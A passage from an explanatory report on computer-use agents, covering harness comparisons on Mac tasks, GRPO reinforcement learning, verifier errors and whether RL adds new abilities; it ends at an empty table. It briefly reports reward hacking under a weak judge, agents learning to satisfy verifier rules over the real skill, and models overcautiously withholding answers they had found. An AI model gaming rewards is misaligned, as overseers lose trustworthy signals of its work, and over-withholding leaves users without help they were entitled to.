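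Many harnesses now combine the two kinds of interface. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), for example, works on OSWorld 2.0 with one component that operates the mouse and keyboard and another that runs commands on the same machine to inspect files and run scripts.

### Three harnesses on a Mac

*MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a harness adds when the model stays the same. Its 676 tasks for Mac applications consist of four versions each of 169 original tasks, some adapted from an earlier benchmark and the rest new. The versions differ in wording and in details such as file names and dates. The agent had up to 50 steps per task.

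The simplest harness gives the model only screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. AgentS3 divides the work among several agents and offers more ways to act. OpenClaw runs on the Mac itself and provides a command line, AppleScript (Apple's language for controlling applications), and a library of skills. A skill is a ready-made guide to one kind of job, such as managing calendar events, often with scripts the agent can run.

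Claude Opus 4.6 completed 39.2% of the tasks with screen control alone, 66.9% with AgentS3 and 73.7% with OpenClaw. Its average number of steps fell from 27.1 with screen control to 8.6 with OpenClaw, while the cost per task rose from $0.98 to $1.35. GPT-5.4 improved only from 58.4% with screen control to 60.7% with OpenClaw, so switching to OpenClaw reversed the ranking of the two models.

Fu and colleagues attribute OpenClaw's lead mainly to its skills. To check this, they separated tasks that a skill covered from tasks that none did, and left out unclear cases.

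| Model | Skill available? | Screen control alone | AgentS3 | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | 55.9% | 84.3% | 89.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No | 16.2% | 48.8% | 45.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 50.5% | 70.2% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 13.8% | 37.5% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 67.6% | 72.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 45.6% | 41.9% | 33.8% |

Skills (ready-made guides) seem to explain why Opus 4.6 did better with OpenClaw than with AgentS3. OpenClaw was five points ahead on tasks with a skill and three points behind on tasks without one. But skills don't explain OpenClaw's lead over screen control, which was 33.5 points on tasks with a skill and 29.4 on tasks without one. With Gemini, that lead was about 30 points in both cases. For these two models, having ways to act other than screen control mattered much more than having a skill.

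The tasks without skills were also harder. Opus 4.6 fell from 84.3% to 48.8% even with AgentS3, which has no skill library, so most of the similar drop with OpenClaw can't come from the missing skills.

GPT-5.4 is the exception. Without a skill, it did 12 points worse with OpenClaw than with the screen alone. Fu and colleagues report the same reversal for five of the eight models they tested, but GPT-5.4 is the only clear case. Two small Qwen models lost less than three points, and two InternVL models couldn't write tool calls in the format OpenClaw requires. Both stopped after one step and completed no tasks.

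The harness and the model therefore have to suit each other. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* found the same on live websites, where Claude models did better with the Browser-Use harness and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. It also found that harnesses built for one kind of task usually beat a general-purpose one, in 9 of 12 comparisons on reproducing research and 11 of 12 on repairing code. The general-purpose harness was cheaper in 20 of those 24 comparisons.

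Agents remained inconsistent even with better tools. Opus 4.6 with OpenClaw succeeded in at least one of four attempts on 85.2% of tasks (pass@4), but in all four on only 58.6% (pass^4). These percentages match whole numbers out of 169, so the four attempts were probably the four versions of each task. If so, changing the wording and details changed whether the agent succeeded on about a quarter of the tasks. GPT-5.4 had almost the same pass@4, 82.8%, but a pass^4 of only 38.5%. A perfect verifier could therefore add up to about 22 points to GPT-5.4's single-attempt score and about 12 points to Opus 4.6's.

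All of these models have since been replaced, and stronger models can sometimes build a tool they lack. Anthropic gave Opus 5 a drawing of a machine part and asked for a three-dimensional model, but gave it no way to view the drawing. Opus 5 wrote its own program to extract the shapes from the pixels and rebuilt the part. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 succeeded repeatedly, while no competing model succeeded in five attempts.

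### Memory, self-checking and questions

Some tools help an agent keep track of its work rather than act on the computer. A memory tool, for example, lets the agent write notes to a file and read them later. Notes can preserve details, such as the account code in an expense claim, that would otherwise be lost when the harness shortens the history. They can also carry lessons from one task to the next. In the OSWorld experiments on repeated runs, such lessons made GPT-5 more dependable but not Claude Sonnet 4.6.

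There is less evidence about notes that an agent takes during a single long task. Anthropic's announcement of Opus 5 quotes a customer whose monitoring agent raised an alarm, found that it was false, and corrected its notes. This is encouraging, but it is only a testimonial. Notes can also do harm if an agent trusts one that is out of date. In OSWorld 2.0's purchase-order task, a note of the $1,000 spending limit would have been wrong as soon as the manager raised the limit.

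Self-checking helps with another kind of failure, mistakes that are visible in the finished work, such as a missing attachment or a total that doesn't add up. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, agents that explicitly verified a result, for example by writing a test or comparing sources, were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. Agents that corrected an error partway through were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed as those that didn't.

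Checking may not have caused all of this difference. An agent has to produce something before it can check it, so the runs without checks include those that went badly wrong before producing anything to check. The amount of checking is also not the only thing that matters. XLANG Lab's agents were verifying something in about 10% of the short stretches of work the researchers labelled, yet skipped checks were still their most widespread failure. An agent that has misunderstood the request will check its work against the same misunderstanding.

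Only the user can settle some of those misunderstandings. On the six OSWorld 2.0 tasks that require asking the user a question, Claude Opus 4.7 had a partial score of 52.0% and GPT-5.5 had 43.1%, although their scores on the whole benchmark were almost equal. Models with similar overall ability may differ in how well they identify when to ask, but six tasks are too few to establish this.

Agents can be too cautious. One benchmark in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* instructs agents not to guess. Some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, followed this instruction so strictly that they withheld answers even after finding the information they needed. An office agent with the same habit would ask the clerk about invoices it had already read correctly.

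## How does reinforcement learning train agents, and what has it gained?

More reasoning and better tools don't change the model itself, so an agent that tends to misread a supplier's dates will keep misreading them. To change the model, developers usually fine-tune it on records of successful attempts, then use reinforcement learning to train it on its own attempts. The gain from each stage varies a lot between projects.

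### Building tasks to practise on

A practice task needs a request, a starting state and a verifier. For the clerk's errand, the starting state could be a copy of the workbook and a replica of the supplier's site with a few unpaid invoices, and the verifier could be a program that checks the saved PDF. The harness must restore the same starting state before every attempt. Otherwise, the PDF from the first attempt would already be in the folder when the second began.

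Requests for training tasks are easy to find, but the files and websites they depend on take work to create. *NorthCUA Technical Report* describes collecting tens of thousands of requests from forums, wikiHow and help pages. Many of these requests depended on files that the team didn't have. For example, if a request is to compare orders with shipments and the team has only a table of orders, an agent makes a shipment table with matching order numbers. For web tasks, agents rebuild parts of public websites as local copies so the harness can reset the records.

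The team also makes new tasks from old ones that already have a working verifier. It can extract part of a task, change a condition, or join two tasks, and it rewrites the verifier to match. It then tests the verifier on prepared results. For example, if the task is to approve some records and export a summary, the verifier should pass a complete result and fail one that lacks the summary or changes a record the user wanted left alone.

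*ScaleCUA* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides this work among several language models. One proposes a task and its verifier, another looks for flaws in the logic, and a third tries the task in an isolated copy of the operating system. This produced more than 24,000 candidate tasks, of which nearly 3,000 were good enough for reinforcement learning. CUA-Gym (NorthCUA Team, 2026) also generates tasks, starting states and verifiers together.

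ScaleCUA then adjusts the tasks to the model. When the model fails a task, ScaleCUA finds the model's first mistake and turns parts of the task into easier tasks. When the model succeeds on several similar tasks, ScaleCUA combines them into a harder one. Adding these tasks raised the trained agent's OSWorld score from 64.6% to 68.7%.

### Fine-tuning on successful recordings

Reinforcement learning builds on a model's successes, so the model must already succeed some of the time. Fine-tuning it on recordings first makes it good enough to do so.

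*OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a small model on only 412 recordings of completed tasks before training it with reinforcement learning on live websites. To produce the recordings, a much larger model attempted each candidate task four times, GPT-4.1 judged the attempts, and the researchers kept the shortest successful attempt at each task they selected. Reinforcement learning then raised the small model's success rate on the hard tasks of Online-Mind2Web by 22.3 percentage points, compared with only 2.3 points when the researchers skipped the fine-tuning.

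A model fine-tuned on 1,900 recordings started out strong but ended up worse after reinforcement learning than the one fine-tuned on 412. Yang and colleagues suspect that too much imitation makes a model harder to change. But they had selected the larger set less carefully, so the quality of the recordings may matter as much as their number.

The NorthCUA Team took the opposite approach. It first trained its models on more than 100,000 recordings of desktop and web tasks, along with about 40,000 examples of finding a control in a screenshot. It then trained them on about 3,000 long recordings, averaging roughly 100 steps each, whose results had all passed a verifier.

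To get recordings of tasks that agents couldn't finish in one attempt, the team saved the machine's state at verified milestones. Suppose an agent updates a business record and prepares a report, but exports it as a PDF whose text can't be searched. The next attempt can start from the finished report and try a different export setting. The original verifier still checks the whole result before the team accepts the recording as a complete success. The team also kept recordings in which the agent made a mistake and corrected it, to teach the model how to recover.

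Agents produced the recordings for this kind of fine-tuning through a lot of trial and error, but the model learns only from the successful attempts. In reinforcement learning, it also learns from its own failures.

### Comparing attempts at the same task

NorthCUA, OpenWebRL and ScaleCUA all use a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times from the same starting state, and each attempt gets a reward, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure. GRPO then calculates an advantage for each attempt:

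advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The advantage is larger in size for a success because successes are rarer. The update makes the model more likely to produce the text and actions from the two successes, and less likely to produce those from the six failures.

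Training limits how much a single update can change the model, which stops one lucky attempt from changing it drastically. In OpenWebRL, the training objective does not improve further when a token's probability is raised by more than 28% or lowered by more than 20%.

The NorthCUA Team reports a group of eight attempts to switch the email program Thunderbird to its Tags view, hide the "Get Messages" button and close the program. In one failed attempt, the agent hid the whole header that contained the button. In a successful one, it hid only the button. The button disappeared from the screen in both, but the verifier distinguished them by reading the saved settings. Five of the eight attempts succeeded, which gives each success an advantage of +0.77 and each failure −1.29.

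Every step of an attempt gets the same advantage, including steps that did not affect the outcome. The two Thunderbird attempts began with the same five actions, so the update discouraged those actions in one attempt and encouraged them in the other. If all eight attempts had begun that way, the effects would have roughly cancelled out, because the advantages in a group add up to zero. But on a task of several hundred steps, the attempts may soon have little in common. One wrong figure near the end can then lead the update to discourage hundreds of correct steps. The NorthCUA Team suggests giving more feedback partway through a task to reduce this problem.

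### Why the signal fades as an agent becomes dependable

If all the attempts in a group succeed, or all fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The table shows how often this happens with groups of eight.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Groups of eight that teach nothing |
|---|---|
| 5% | 66% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 50% | 1% |
| 80% | 17% |
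| 95% | 66% |
| 99% | 92% |

An agent trained with GRPO therefore learns most from tasks that it completes on some attempts but not others, like the 42% of OSWorld tasks on which GPT-5 had mixed results over ten runs. This makes GRPO a promising remedy for unreliability, but it becomes less effective as the agent improves. Once an agent succeeds 95% of the time, two-thirds of the groups of eight attempts contain no failure to learn from. A single failure in a group of eight gets a strong advantage of −2.65, but the developer has to run many attempts to find such failures.

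Developers mostly respond by choosing other tasks. The NorthCUA Team made at least five trial attempts at each candidate task and kept those with mixed results. Yang and colleagues discard groups in which every attempt gets the same reward. Lv and colleagues keep a running estimate of the agent's success rate p on each task and give the task a weight of

exp[−(p − 0.5)² / (2 × 0.25²)]

ScaleCUA gives a task with a 50% success rate a weight of 1 and a task with a 95% success rate a weight of about 0.2, so the agent practises the harder task about five times as often. Before training starts, ScaleCUA also removes tasks that are too easy or too hard, for example those with success rates above 90% or below 10%. To preserve variety, it chooses a fifth of each batch at random from the remaining tasks. Without this task selection, the agent scored 63.7% on OSWorld instead of 68.7%.

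Choosing tasks this way raises the average score efficiently, but it gives the agent less practice on tasks it has nearly mastered. The clerk needs the agent to improve on those tasks, from 95% to 99%.

Larger groups would help. At a 95% success rate, only 19% of groups of 32 would have no failures, but each group takes four times as many attempts as a group of eight. Joining tasks together may be more efficient. If an agent has a 95% chance of completing each of ten independent tasks, it has a 60% chance of completing all ten in a row, and nearly every group of eight will include both successes and failures. NorthCUA and ScaleCUA both join tasks, mainly to make them harder, but this also makes rare failures common. However, one verdict then covers ten times as much work, which makes it harder to learn which part went wrong.

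### What each stage has gained

The table lists the gains from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning separately where the developers reported them separately. All results are from 2026, and NorthCUA's are from November. NorthCUA's starting score was measured after its broad first stage of training.

| Agent and test | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
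| OpenWebRL-4B, three live-web tests | 39.3% | 52.0% | 68.4% |
| OpenWebRL-8B, three live-web tests | 48.0% | 56.7% | 68.7% |
| NorthCUA-Nano, OSWorld-Verified | 68.7% | 76.1% | 78.9% |
| NorthCUA-Mini, OSWorld-Verified | 68.3% | 83.3% | 85.3% |
| NorthCUA-Pro, OSWorld-Verified | 75.8% | 85.9% | 88.6% |
| NorthCUA-Nano, OSWorld 2.0 binary | 0.9% | 12.0% | 13.0% |
| NorthCUA-Mini, OSWorld 2.0 binary | 2.8% | 18.5% | 18.5% |
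| NorthCUA-Pro, OSWorld 2.0 binary | 9.3% | 27.3% | 30.6% |
| NorthCUA-Nano, OSWorld 2.0 partial | 24.2% | 40.9% | 45.6% |
| NorthCUA-Mini, OSWorld 2.0 partial | 25.6% | 46.3% | 50.1% |
| NorthCUA-Pro, OSWorld 2.0 partial | 30.6% | 63.6% | 66.8% |
| ScaleCUA (Qwen3.5-9B), OSWorld | 41.8% | not given | 68.7% |

Reinforcement learning added 16.4 points to OpenWebRL-4B's score, compared with 12.7 from fine-tuning. The small model overtook the model that had produced its recordings, which is almost sixty times larger and averaged 62.3% on the same tests. On Online-Mind2Web, its average number of steps per task fell from 14.0 to 8.9 during reinforcement learning, though it wrote more at each step, particularly when working out what was blocking its progress.

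For these scores, Yang and colleagues followed the usual test procedure and ran the agents through a paid browser service that solves CAPTCHAs and reduces blocking. An ordinary user would face these obstacles, so the scores measure the agents' skill more than their ability to access websites.

Reinforcement learning added only 2.0 to 2.9 points to NorthCUA's scores on OSWorld-Verified, or about seven to ten more tasks out of 361. The gain looks a little better when measured by the reduction in failures, which fell by about 12% for Nano and Mini and 19% for Pro. OpenWebRL-4B's failures fell by 34%.

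On the longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0, reinforcement learning raised the NorthCUA models' partial scores by 3.2 to 4.7 points but led to few additional completed tasks. Out of 108 tasks, Nano completed one more, Mini completed no more, and Pro completed three or four more. These changes are too small to show that reinforcement learning reliably helps agents complete long tasks. Fine-tuning on long recordings had a much larger effect, tripling Pro's completion rate.

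The amount of fine-tuning probably explains part of the difference between the projects. NorthCUA's models had already learned from a huge number of recordings and had fewer failures left to remove. The two OpenWebRL models also fit this explanation, since the larger one started reinforcement learning with a higher score, gained less and finished with almost the same score as the smaller one. But the projects also used different tests and practice tasks, and their before-and-after comparisons include any benefit of simply training for longer.

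ScaleCUA's gain of 26.9 points covers its whole training process. Lv and colleagues trained the model on an initial set of tasks before the final round of reinforcement learning, and their main results don't show how much each stage contributed. NorthCUA-Nano, which starts from the same Qwen3.5-9B model, matched ScaleCUA's 68.7% before any reinforcement learning, although it was allowed 100 steps per task and ScaleCUA only 50. A large gain in a project that uses reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning caused it.

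These are all average scores, so they can't show how often an agent would repeat its successes. The practice tasks also cover some of the same applications as the tests, so it is unclear how well the gains transfer to unfamiliar software.

### When the verifier is wrong

Human experts agreed with ScaleCUA's verifiers on 82.5% of the attempts they checked, so the verifiers were wrong about more than one in six. These verifiers had already passed several rounds of automatic checks.

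GRPO can magnify such errors. Suppose all eight attempts at a hard task fail, but the verifier accepts one by mistake. That attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, compared with +1.73 for each real success in the earlier example. The model learns to repeat the failed attempt, whereas with a correct verifier it would have learned nothing from the group.

Wrong rejections matter more as the agent improves. If an agent succeeds on 95 of 100 attempts and the verifier wrongly rejects 5% of the successes, the verifier rejects about ten attempts in total, and nearly half of those are successes. Training a dependable agent therefore requires a verifier that makes fewer mistakes than the agent.

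Faulty tests can distort the training of coding agents in the same way. Training on the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro, for example, could penalise an agent for good work or teach it to guess what the tests require.

Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, tried to correct for a verifier's errors. Their verifier was a small vision-language model that saw only the instruction and the final screenshot. They measured how often it accepted failures (a) and how often it rejected successes (b), then replaced its verdict v, which is 1 or 0, with

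corrected reward = (v − a) / (1 − a − b)

If the verifier accepts 10% of failures and rejects 20% of successes, an accepted attempt gets a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. Over many attempts, the rewards then average 1 for real successes and 0 for real failures, although individual verdicts may still be wrong.

Training with corrected rewards raised the agent's success rate on OSWorld from 28.3% to 43.2%, though only part of this gain came from the correction. Across tests on macOS, Windows and Linux, training with the verifier's uncorrected verdicts raised scores by about 7.5 points on average, and correcting the verdicts added another 5.1, for a total gain of 12.6 points.

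This correction wouldn't help with GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation. Subtracting one constant from every reward and dividing by another beforehand doesn't change the resulting advantages. Sumyk and Kosovan used PPO, an older method in which a second model predicts how well an attempt should go. The correction also assumes that the error rates stay the same. If a verifier accepts PDFs that look right but contain the wrong invoices, training may teach the agent to produce more of them.

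Yang and colleagues found that an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model was too weak a judge. An agent trained with it earned higher rewards in training but did much worse on the test, a case of reward hacking. They then trained a judge of the same size on 12,500 attempts that GPT-4.1 had labelled. It agreed with GPT-4.1 on 89.8% of new attempts, and an agent trained with it scored 68.3%, compared with 68.4% when GPT-4.1 was the judge. A good judge therefore doesn't have to be large, though it can agree with GPT-4.1 and still be wrong.

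Verifiers that follow fixed rules may reject a valid answer that their author didn't think of, stop working when an application is updated, or require the name of a chief executive who has since left. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed rules with a model judge on about 1,000 recorded attempts. The two disagreed on 71, and people who rechecked these without knowing which method had produced each verdict agreed with the model more often.

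Their own judge, SeekJudge, first turns the recording into a written timeline. It then picks one screenshot at a time and generates a specific question about it, for up to eight rounds. They designed it this way because model judges became less accurate when shown many screenshots at once, even when the decisive one was among them.

Wan and colleagues then trained two models on three groups of OSWorld tasks, with rewards from either SeekJudge or the benchmark's own rules. On new tasks, the agents trained with SeekJudge had a success rate 3.3 points higher on average, with a standard error of 1.15. On the practice tasks, the agents trained with the rules did better. Qwen3-VL-8B succeeded on 56.2% of practice tasks when trained with the rules and 48.9% when trained with SeekJudge, but on new tasks the rates were 30.2% and 31.6%. Perhaps the agents trained with the rules had learned to satisfy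 those rules instead of learning the skill.

This is encouraging but limited evidence for model judges. Each group had only 12 to 24 training and test tasks, and in one group Qwen3-VL-8B did better with fixed rules than with a model judge. Two other model judges also did about five points worse than the rules with that model.

SeekJudge may do better because its scores are graded, rather than because its verdicts are more accurate. Each score also reflects the quality of the individual steps, so two successful attempts can get different rewards, and the model can still learn from a group in which every attempt succeeds. But GRPO can exaggerate trivial differences. If half the attempts score 0.90 and half score 0.91, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if the lower-scoring half had failed completely.

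### What practice costs

Training even a small agent takes many attempts. OpenWebRL-4B's training collected about 54,000 attempts and took around 300 hours of computing on Nvidia's B200 chips. A typical run also called GPT-4.1 as the judge 43,200 times, which cost about $545. The agent had at most 30 steps per task, far fewer than many tasks in OSWorld 2.0 require.

Much of the expense comes from the environments. Every attempt needs its own browser or virtual machine, and expensive chips sit idle while a page loads. Wan and colleagues use this idle time to start judging the attempt before it ends. Training on live websites saves developers the work of building copies, but it has the same drawbacks as testing on them.

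Screenshots add to the data and computation that training requires. In one of the NorthCUA Team's training runs, a typical batch of image data took up 110.9 GiB before compression and 2.7 GiB after. Lv and colleagues made each round of training 2.83 times faster by keeping only recent screenshots and processing several steps together.

An agent can keep fewer screenshots without performing worse. In one ScaleCUA task, the agent had to save several blog articles as PDFs and name each file after its article. It succeeded in seven of eight attempts when it kept five screenshots, but in none when it kept one or fifteen. With one it forgot the naming rule, and with fifteen it got stuck repeating itself. OpenWebRL did well with a single screenshot, but it also kept everything the model had written at earlier steps. Removing that earlier reasoning lowered its score on Online-Mind2Web by 23.7 points.

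### What companies disclose

Most of this evidence comes from open models because, as Yang and colleagues point out, the strongest web agents are mostly proprietary, with closed training data and methods. Some companies publish part of their approach. ByteDance described the training algorithm and the kind of environment it used for UI-TARS-2, but released no model weights, data or code, according to a survey by the same researchers. Qwen-CUA's developers have explained how they keep long attempts from counting for more than short ones.

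Open models now perform well enough for their results to be relevant to commercial agents. NorthCUA-Pro scores 88.6% on OSWorld-Verified, above the 86.0% reported for Claude Fable 5, and its 30.6% completion rate on OSWorld 2.0 is close to Claude Opus 5's 31.4%. But without a comparable breakdown for the commercial models, outsiders can't tell how much of their recent improvement came from reinforcement learning and how much from better recordings, larger models or better harnesses.

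## Does reinforcement learning teach new abilities, and where does it stop helping?

Reinforcement learning can raise an agent's average score by making it succeed more often on tasks it could already complete occasionally, or by enabling it to complete tasks it couldn't before. Researchers disagree about how much of the gain is new ability. If none of it is, the model's earlier training limits what the agent can do, and reinforcement learning only brings it closer to that limit.

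### Giving the starting model more attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models overtook them. On one maths benchmark, with 128 attempts per problem, a 32-billion-parameter model solved around 9% more of the problems before reinforcement learning than after it.

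A model given many attempts may guess the right answer, so the researchers read the reasoning behind some of the rarest successes. In one set of school-level maths problems, the starting model reached the right answer to 25 that it usually got wrong, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained sound reasoning. The starting model also assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had made existing solutions easier to find but had lost some of the rarer ones. Learning from a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, did extend what a model could solve.

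Later work on mathematics mostly agrees. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026), an independent researcher's study of 20 published models, separates three sources of improvement in maths and physics: finishing before the token limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the starting model had got wrong in all eight attempts. The third source added at most 2.1 percentage points on any test. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, about five held up on closer inspection. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model got right only after training. The starting model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. However, longer training did improve reasoning modestly.

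Some of the supporting evidence is weak. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a 14-billion-parameter model's success on single attempts by 2.1 points but lowered its success over 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. Those two percentages match 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the drop may reflect a single problem.

There is good reason to expect a limit to what reinforcement learning can teach, because GRPO has no success to reinforce when every attempt at a task fails. But a model can still get better at a task it never completes in its practice attempts by learning parts of it elsewhere. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) describes research in which models learned individual skills through fine-tuning and learned to combine them through reinforcement learning. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026),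 also concludes that new behaviour is most likely to appear near the edge of what the starting model can do.

### Searching in two steps

Yue and colleagues suggested that training over many turns of interaction with an environment might get past the limit they had found. Developers train agents this way, and Zhai, Shao and colleagues reported in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (April 2026) that it does get past that limit.

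Their measure, pass@(k,T), is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt may use the tool at most T times. With T = 0, it becomes ordinary pass@k. T matters because extra attempts can't always replace extra tool calls. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, an agent normally has to look up the film to learn the director's name before it can search for the director.

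The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 200 questions with a search tool that covered ten paragraphs per question. They trained one version to imitate model solutions and another with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. They then gave every version 64 attempts at each test question, with up to five searches per attempt.

| Questions solved at least once, out of 100 | Starting model | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Gained and lost through reinforcement learning |
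|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, no tool | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 gained, 3 lost |
| Comparing two things | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 gained, 1 lost |
| Two-step search | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 gained, 1 lost |

On the two-step questions, the gap between the starting model and the GRPO-trained model widened as the number of attempts grew, whereas in mathematics it narrowed. On the five questions gained through training, the starting model had usually found the right first paragraph but then searched for the wrong thing, while the trained model copied the name linking the two steps directly into its next search.

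Five questions gained and one lost is very little evidence for a general conclusion. If each of the six changes were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The maths test also shows how much scores can vary by chance. Fine-tuning on search questions raised the maths score by five questions, more than the four-question gain behind the main claim. With 150 training steps left, the GRPO version solved 78 two-step questions, one more than the starting model.

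The evidence comparing the two kinds of training is stronger. The GRPO version solved nine two-step questions that the fine-tuned version didn't, and the reverse happened once. A split this uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. However, the fine-tuned version had learned by copying 200 solutions that followed a fixed template, and it tried far fewer different searches afterwards. Richer example solutions might not have had that effect.

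It is also doubtful that most of these questions needed two steps. With only one search allowed, the starting model answered 67 of the 100 within 64 attempts. Perhaps one paragraph often gave the model enough to answer the question or guess the rest.

Zhai and colleagues say the starting model could not solve the gained questions with any number of attempts, but they only tried 64. A model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt fails all 64 more than half the time. If training raises that chance to 5%, the model will almost certainly succeed at least once, and the question will look newly solvable. Their finding that training mostly shifted the model toward strategies it already had is consistent with this. There may be no sharp line between learning something new and doing something very rare more often.

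### A larger test

Zhu, Jin and colleagues ran a much broader test in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (November 2026). They trained models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on several kinds of task and gave them up to 128 attempts. The trained agents stayed ahead of the starting models throughout, including on Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks and with two other training methods. This makes the result of Zhai and colleagues less likely to be an accident of one small experiment.

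The lead depended on how many turns an agent had. The table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter model, where a task counts as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeded. FrozenLake is a game in which the player must cross a grid without falling into holes. BudgetMix is the researchers' own variant of reinforcement learning.

| Task and share of the maximum turns | Starting model | Ordinary GRPO | GRPO with BudgetMix |
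|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, 25% | 30.3% | 28.7% | 37.6% |
| FrozenLake, 100% | 61.6% | 72.4% | 73.5% |
| Revising a program after tests, 25% | 34.0% | 29.2% | 38.1% |
| Revising a program after tests, 100% | 48.3% | 59.0% | 61.2% |
| Calling software tools, 25% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 8.5% |
| Calling software tools, 100% | 26.4% | 30.2% | 30.8% |
| Querying a database, 25% | 23.1% | 23.1% | 28.9% |
| Querying a database, 100% | 33.5% | 46.0% | 47.5% |

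With a quarter of the turns, ordinary training brought no benefit on any of the four tasks. To find out why, the researchers put the trained and starting models in identical situations and compared their next actions. The trained model chose better in only 46.8% of the programming situations and 42.8% of the FrozenLake ones, but after a mistake it chose better about two-thirds of the time. When both models continued from the same mistake, the trained one completed 38.5% of the programming tasks, compared with 22.9% for the starting model.

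An agent that recovers better from mistakes can finish more tasks without making better choices at a typical step. This fits the finding in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) that reinforcement learning mainly changed how command-line agents selected and combined skills they already had.

Zhu and colleagues created the mistakes artificially by making a bad move or having a weaker model damage the program. An agent's own mistakes may be harder for it to notice, because it still has the misunderstanding that caused them. Better recovery also doesn't help with mistakes that can't be undone, such as a payment to the wrong supplier.

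BudgetMix addresses this by giving each group of training attempts a random turn limit, from a tenth of the maximum to all of it, and showing the agent how many turns remain. When the limit is tight, only attempts with good early choices earn a reward. With a quarter of the turns, agents trained this way beat ordinarily trained agents on all four tasks, and they did no worse with the full number. So the weakness under tight limits seems to come from how developers usually set up training, rather than from reinforcement learning itself. The comparison favoured BudgetMix, though, because only its agents had practised under short limits.

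All of these experiments used small models, so they don't show whether a commercial model such as GPT-6 Astra, which starts with far more knowledge, would mostly gain new abilities or mostly become more reliable.

### Dependability doesn't require new abilities

Suppose an agent completes a task on 40% of attempts before training and 90% afterwards. By Yue and colleagues' standard, it has learned nothing new, since 64 attempts would almost certainly have included a success even before training. But its chance of succeeding three times in a row has risen from 6% to 73%. The clerk, whose invoices need checking every week, would care much more about this increase than about whether the ability is new.

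New abilities can also make an agent more dependable. For example, an agent that learns to notice a failed export will complete more of its runs. But new abilities don't always have this effect. On the two-step questions, reinforcement learning lowered single-attempt success from 36.3% to 33.5%, even as it raised the number of questions solved within 64 attempts. On the comparison questions, it raised single-attempt success from 18.6% to 27.8%.

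For people who use agents, the dispute is therefore mostly about how far reinforcement learning can improve an agent. If Yue and colleagues are right about agents as well as mathematics, developers will eventually need better starting models to improve agents further. Several other things can stop reinforcement learning from helping long before an agent reaches that limit.

### Which of 300 steps went wrong?

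GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same credit or blame, so it can take a great many attempts to reinforce good steps more than bad ones. Suppose choosing the right menu early on raises the chance of success from 50% to 52%. Distinguishing that difference from luck by outcomes alone would take roughly 5,000 attempts with each choice. Real training is more efficient because the same choice comes up in many tasks, but long tasks are slow and expensive to repeat.

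*KV-Skill* (2026) compared two ways to improve a small model's success rate on simulated household tasks described in text. Using rewards given at the end of each task raised it from 30.6% to 42.3%, while imitating successful attempts raised it to 69.4%. The paper attributes the difference mainly to the difficulty of working out which actions deserved the reward. Its unusual method leaves the model itself unchanged, so the exact numbers may not apply to ordinary training.

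Feedback after each step helps when it is accurate. In FrozenLake, a program can calculate exactly how good every move is, and Zhu and colleagues found that rewards based on this calculation largely fixed the weakness under tight turn limits. Steps in office work can't be scored this way. On tasks with software tools, two training methods that estimate each step's value did no better than GRPO when turns were short.

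*ComputerSD* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses changes on the screen as feedback. After each action, a second model compares the screenshots taken before and after, scores the step, and writes advice on what to do and what to avoid. The training software then recalculates how likely each word of the agent's response would have been if the agent had seen this advice. The response is credited for words that become more likely and penalised for those that become less likely.

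Used alone, this signal was often wrong. More than 80% of the tokens in correct steps became less likely once the advice was visible. Du and colleagues therefore give more weight to changes that agree with the second model's score for the step, while keeping the usual GRPO reward for the outcome. Their two agents then matched GRPO's final result after about 56% and 22% as many practice attempts, though one did worse than with GRPO alone when the weighting was removed. The trained agent works without the second model.

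### Unfamiliar software

Du and colleagues also tested whether the training carried over to kinds of tasks the agents hadn't practised. They left two categories of OSWorld tasks out of training, Chrome browser tasks and tasks involving several applications, and added a separate test on Windows.

| Model (September 2026) | Trained categories | Held-out categories | Windows test |
|---|---|---|---|
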